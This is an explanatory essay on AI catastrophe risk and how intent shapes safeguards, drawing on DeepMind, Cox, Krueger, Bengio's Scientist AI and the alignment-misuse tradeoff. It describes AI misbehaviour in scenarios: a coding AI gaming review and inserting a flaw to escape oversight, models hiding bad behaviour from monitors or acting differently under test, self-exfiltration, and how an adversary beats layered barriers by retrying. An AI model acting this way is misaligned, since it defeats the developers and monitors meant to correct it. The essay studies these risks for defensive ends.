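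The exception is a process that people can no longer stop by the time they agree it is dangerous. If the damage in the example became irreversible after one year instead of ten, there would be time for only one attempt to prevent it, and that attempt would fail half the time even if nobody resisted. The greenhouse gases RAND considers would keep warming the planet for centuries after the last factory closed. Carlsmith says pathogens and computer viruses are closer analogies to rogue AI than contamination is, because they copy themselves, but adds that they lack the relevant intelligence. Both can still survive attempts to remove them. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics, and smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

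### Whose intent each outcome needs

A catastrophe does not require an AI that intends harm, and it may not require a person who does either. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction by AI is very unlikely, accept that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. They think a flawed, fairly unintelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. If the AI only gave a false warning and leaders then launched a real attack, those leaders would intend to kill people, though for a mistaken reason. But if an AI error cut off electricity and water across a continent for months, people could die without anyone having intended it.

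Human extinction differs from other catastrophes because every surviving community must also die out. Killing everyone quickly with nuclear weapons or pathogens seems to require an AI, a person, or a person using an AI to pursue the last communities. A slower extinction might not require this. It could follow from an irreversible change to the environment, a second disaster that struck the survivors of the first, or an economy run by machines that left people without food. Researchers have studied these routes much less than deliberate attacks, and each requires several unlikely things to go wrong. Intent therefore probably makes extinction much more likely, but the evidence does not show that extinction is impossible without it.

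Permanent disempowerment requires the least hostility of the three. RAND's figures on survivors don't apply to it, because all 8 billion people could still be alive. In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems intend to gain power, but he calls the result "unintentional" because people did not choose it. In gradual disempowerment, there may be no AI that seeks power, only many people and companies handing decisions to AI one after another. A small group could also deliberately use obedient AI to take power from everyone else, in which case only humans would intend the outcome.

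## Whether intent changes how risks should be reduced

The precautions needed against a catastrophe can depend on who, if anyone, is trying to cause it. Better maintenance records would have stopped the grid planner from burning out a worn line by mistake, but they would not stop a saboteur who falsifies the records.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind group severe risks from AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They prefer this to grouping by subject, such as biology or computer security, because they want each group to contain risks that similar safeguards can reduce.

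| Risk area | What happens | What mainly drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does something its developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

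The areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, and developers would then need safeguards against both the AI and the criminal.

Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. They set mistakes aside because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. Ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary, and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They expect it to work about as well on AI. They also argue that any defence strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop a mistake.

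The rarity of severe harm from past human mistakes is less reassuring than it sounds. Shah and colleagues admit that such harm is rare partly because they set the bar for it so high. Few machines have ever been able to kill millions of people through one error, so there have been few chances for this to happen. Defences against attackers also often work by checking who is giving the orders, which does not stop mistakes by someone with permission, and the grid planner had permission for everything it did.

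Even DeepMind's account has two exceptions. An AI doing research might develop a destructive technology without recognising the danger, as it might have done with mirror bacteria if scientists had not already warned about them. Competition with a rival might also lead armed forces to rely on AI where the stakes are extreme. These exceptions are large, since they cover cases like the fusion generator and much of the danger from false warnings of nuclear attack.

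The word "adversary" also fits some misaligned systems badly. Here it means a system that adapts its behaviour to defeat safeguards. A loan-scoring model biased against a minority group counts as misaligned under DeepMind's broad definition of knowing, but it doesn't hide its bias or try to evade an auditor. Ordinary testing can find that bias, but it is much less reliable against a system that adapts.

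### Three barriers

Suppose that three barriers stand between an AI and some dangerous equipment. One program checks its commands, another limits its access, and a human supervisor approves the result. Each barrier lets a bad command through 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. A bad command that the AI issues by mistake has to pass all three at once, which happens with probability

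0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million tries.

An adversary may be able to work on one barrier at a time and keep its progress. For example, it could try different wordings until one gets past the command check, then reuse that wording while it works on the access limit. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, each barrier takes 100 tries on average, and all three take about 300. If the same three barriers had to fail independently on the same try, it would take a million tries on average.

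The adversary need not be malicious. The AI that maximised electricity would look for a way round a closed valve simply because the valve reduced its score. Training can also defeat a barrier without anyone intending it to. If developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor catches it behaving badly, the training may favour whatever bad behaviour the monitor misses. Shah and colleagues warn that the model could learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it, so developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

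Defenders can limit the number of tries. If the adversary loses all access after ten tries, its chance of getting past the three barriers is about one in 9,000. Monitoring is especially valuable against an adversary because each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to detect the adversary and shut it out. But a ban achieves little if the user can open a new account, and someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like.

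The one-in-a-million figure is also correct only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared fault that makes all three fail at once, perhaps because the same AI model runs both programs and advises the supervisor. Each barrier still fails 1 per cent of the time, but about one bad command in a thousand now gets past all three. An AI that issued ten bad commands a week would cause a disaster about once every two years, compared with once every 1,900 years if the barriers were independent.

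The shared fault helps the adversary much less, lowering its average from 300 tries to about 270, which is about a quarter as many as blind chance takes. DeepMind's case for worrying less about mistakes therefore depends on how independently the safeguards fail, and copies of one AI model tend to miss the same things.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies often estimate the risk of an attack with the formula

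Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

A common formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the use of this formula to decide how to protect American infrastructure from terrorists. Among other things, he objected that the three factors can be correlated and that attackers are intelligent and adapt to what they learn.

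For example, suppose an attack on one of a company's two substations would succeed 50 per cent of the time, and an attack on the other 10 per cent of the time. A successful attack on either would cost $100 million. If the company expects one attack this year and uses the average vulnerability of 30 per cent, it estimates a loss of $30 million. But an attacker who can tell which substation is weaker will choose that one, so the expected loss is $50 million. If the company made the stronger substation completely secure, its estimate would fall to $25 million, but the expected loss would still be $50 million.

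In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) give an example in which the right defence depends on what the attacker can find out. Attack A would succeed 30 per cent of the time and attack B 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people. The defender has the resources for either strong protection against one attack, which would cut the deaths to 100,000, or weaker protection against both, which would cut them to 200,000.

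An attacker with no further information would choose B, so the defender should put everything into protecting against B. But suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. The attacker then uses B 60 per cent of the time and turns to A the other 40 per cent. The average number of lives saved is

- strong protection against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000;
- weaker protection against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

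Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can respond to a published risk estimate in a way that makes it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may be too hard, and so chooses the one ranked third.

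Giving attackers more information can also make people safer. If the attacker in the example could check both attacks beforehand, it would learn 28 per cent of the time that neither would work, and would give up. A defender with strong defences may therefore gain by letting attackers know about them.

The Federation of American Scientists uses the formula only as a rough guide in its 2026 report and cites Cox's warning that attackers adapt. Used this way, the formula is a helpful reminder that people can reduce a risk without changing anyone's intentions. The Federation gives the example of polio vaccination, which greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus. A virus has no intentions, so "threat" needs a loose meaning if the formula is to cover more than attacks. The Federation also notes that threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate for very autonomous AI, because weak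 oversight is a vulnerability that could turn the AI itself into a threat.

Cox's criticism also applies to the worked example about people seeking a weapon, in which the chatbot's help with the design raised the expected number of events from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. If a safeguard denied this help to 90 per cent of the seekers and none of them got it elsewhere, the number would fall to 0.0019. But as Shah and colleagues point out, an adversary can switch to a less secure AI system. If half of the people who were refused did so, the number would fall only to about 0.006, which is about half the reduction.

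An AI system that causes harm by mistake won't try to get around a fix. If an engineer gives the grid planner the missing maintenance record, the planner won't respond by making a different mistake. However, as Perrow argued, a new safety device can introduce faults of its own.

### Between accident and misuse

Sorting risks by intent can also leave out people who want no harm but knowingly accept the danger. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, asked people to stop dividing the risk of existential catastrophe into accidents and misuse. To him, "accident" suggests something unpredictable, and "misuse" suggests a villain trying to destroy the world. He expects something in between, where people recklessly release AI because they will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

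Suppose a company would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, but that this adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million. Nobody at the company wants a catastrophe, though its analysts may have described the danger in detail.

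Several researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when he saw the real problem as incentives that push them to be less careful.

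Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep the distinction between an AI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and an AI killing everyone because they wanted it to. He said newcomers keep assuming he means the second, however often he explains that he means the first. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes did agree that accident and misuse are not the only possibilities. If two countries used AI to fight a war and everyone died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call it either.

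Others suggested different words, such as "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who also works on AI risk, thought this would backfire, because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was for someone else.

Much of this argument is about a word, but I think Krueger is right about the practical problem. DeepMind's four areas are better than two because they include structural risks and limit "mistakes" to harm that the AI didn't know it would cause. But a developer who releases a model despite a serious warning still doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Such a developer needs restraints such as liability, outside inspection or a legal duty to delay the release, which differ from those needed for a hostile user or an AI that makes mistakes.

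### What each safeguard can stop

The table compares five kinds of safeguard. The judgements are rough, and how well each safeguard works depends on how people carry it out.

| Safeguard | Against a hostile user | Against an AI's mistake | Against an AI that adapts to defeat safeguards | Against harmful competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Useful if testers try as hard as attackers would | Strong if tests resemble real use | Weak if the AI behaves differently when tested | Weak unless every competitor has to test |
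| Access limits | Strong until someone steals or publishes the model | Strong if they keep the AI away from dangerous equipment | Useful while the limits hold | Weak if rivals gain by loosening them |
| Alignment training | Useful, but users may get round refusals | Weak if the AI lacks vital information | Potentially the best remedy | Weak by itself |
| Staged deployment | Useful for finding misuse early | Strong if early errors are small | Weak if the AI waits for more power | Useful for buying time, but cautious companies may lose business |
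| Social resilience | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage unless the AI keeps attacking | Useful if people can keep their income and influence |

Testing is most informative about failures that happen at random. If an AI handles 3,000 realistic cases without a serious error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious errors in similar cases is below about 0.1 per cent. But an attacker will look for cases that the testers left out. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest giving test teams advantages that real attackers may lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also suggest training or prompting a model to try to cause harm, then checking whether the safeguards around it hold. Because the testers assume the worst, they don't have to work out what the model intends, which is difficult.

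Releasing a system in stages works well for self-driving cars. A small trial will probably show if a car can't cope with snow, and engineers can correct the problem before selling thousands of cars. But an adversarial AI might behave well until the trial is over. In one of DeepMind's scenarios, developers reward a coding AI according to how many of its changes go into use. The AI learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code, and it takes shortcuts only when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Because its record looks good, the developers give it more permissions and less oversight. It then adds a flaw that lets it release code without review.

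Better alignment might have prevented that, but it would not prevent every harm. Shah and colleagues also consider an AI that designs a new chemical compound that proves destructive in a way the AI did not foresee. Developers who knew everything the AI knew would still have no warning. More knowledge, better testing, or a rule against making large amounts of a new compound at once might help.

Access limits can work whatever the AI is trying to do. If the grid planner can change only one line at a time, it can't black out a whole region with one command, by mistake or on purpose. DeepMind expects AI systems to do more specialised jobs than human employees do, which would make it easier to restrict each system to the access it needs. A related safeguard, called a *shield*, checks that each action is safe before the AI carries it out. Engineers have used a shield with an AI that controls a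 data centre's cooling. But limits on who may use an AI would not stop the inventor of the fusion generator, who wanted only to provide cheap power.

Chin recommends customer checks and stronger security to reduce intentional harm, and clearer accountability and research into the causes of past failures to reduce unintentional harm. Learning from past failures requires that they be small enough to survive, so it is much better suited to power cuts than to a new pathogen.

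Resilience helps even when other safeguards have failed. A hospital's generator keeps the lights on whether a mistake or an attack cut the power, though resilience would be less effective against an adversary that kept attacking the generators. The Federation of American Scientists recommends stronger public health plans and better preparation for cyberattacks, but warns that resilience does not excuse failing to prevent harm.

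### An AI built to have no aims

A more ambitious approach is to build a capable AI that has no aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems.

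Scientist AI would be trained to explain why people wrote what they did, rather than to imitate their writing as chatbots are. If a text says that a medicine is safe, the system would treat "someone wrote that the medicine is safe" as the fact to explain. Possible explanations would include that the medicine is safe and that the writer wants to sell it.

An AI that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues note that if such an AI aimed to make accurate predictions over the long term, it might benefit from making the world more predictable. Some predictions can also come true because people act on them. Suppose customers will panic and withdraw their money if the AI says their bank is likely to fail. The bank would then fail 5 per cent of the time if the AI announced a 5 per cent chance of failure, and 95 per cent of the time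 if it announced 95 per cent. Both forecasts are equally accurate, so rewarding accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer the less harmful one.

Bengio and colleagues would ask the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect events. This leaves only one correct answer about the bank, but that answer may be wrong in the real world, where people read the forecast.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea into a formal safety argument. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, summarises it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The main requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do this. The argument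 rests on assumptions that LawZero proposes to test by experiment.

Even if it succeeds, the argument covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero says the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents that people build on top of the predictor. An honest predictor might tell an attacker which weapon design would work. LawZero plans to add a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too risky, but whoever controls the system might be able to remove it. LawZero has also appointed a board to oversee difficult decisions because, as Bengio told Fortune (2026), even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

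Scientist AI might do more to prevent mistakes. As a guardrail, it could estimate the chance of harm from every action another AI proposed, even if no user thought to ask.

A guardrail would still have to withstand adversaries. Suppose it misses one harmful action in every thousand. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes a single harmful action by mistake. But if the agent can keep revising its proposal, and each version has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, it will succeed within a thousand tries about 63 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues would make the guardrail stricter when its estimate is uncertain. Developers could also shut down an agent after a few rejected proposals.

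### When alignment makes misuse easier

A safeguard against one danger can make another worse. After the September 11 attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not easily break down. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, see a similar tradeoff in AI alignment. They consider future AI agents that are better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned agent might take control from humanity. An aligned one would do what certain people wanted, and those people might use it to take control themselves, which they could hardly do with an AI that ignored their instructions. Making AI easier to control therefore also makes it more useful to a would-be dictator.

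If an AI were aligned to give proper weight to everyone's interests, nobody could use it against anyone else. But in practice, the people who control a model can usually retrain it, and the methods that make a model honest and helpful can also make it serve a small group. Even the common safety goal of *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct its goals, carries this risk, because those people may have terrible aims.

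Removing an AI's goals would not prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, while an AI without goals could not choose to resist. They therefore expect that making AI less agentic would reduce the risk from misalignment but increase the risk from misuse. This is a difficulty for Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals. Its guardrail could block dangerous requests, but the system would not try to stop someone from switching the guardrail off.

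Alignment may still be worth pursuing despite this tradeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1 to 5 per cent. If the two can't both happen, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 11 to 7 per cent. But if the chance of misuse rose to 12 per cent instead, the total would rise to 14 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative.

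Companies have a strong reason to make AI follow instructions, because customers pay for it. If they would do this even without safety research, that research adds less to the risk of misuse than the argument suggests, and its main effect may be to make models better at refusing dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see less of a tradeoff in research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour harder to change with unusual or deceptive prompts. However, a very robust model with bad goals might be harder to correct.

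They are more confident about social measures that would reduce both dangers. Slowing the race between developers would give everyone more time to find faults and write rules. Independent assessors could check models for misalignment and opportunities for misuse before release, and liability would give companies a reason to prevent both. Publishing a model for anyone to download is harder to judge. It helps independent researchers study safety and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also lets attackers remove the safeguards.

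Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Laws and police can affect who gets access to an AI and what people do with it, but they might be powerless once someone has released an AI that is able and determined to disempower humanity. Measures against a sudden takeover would therefore have to work before the release.
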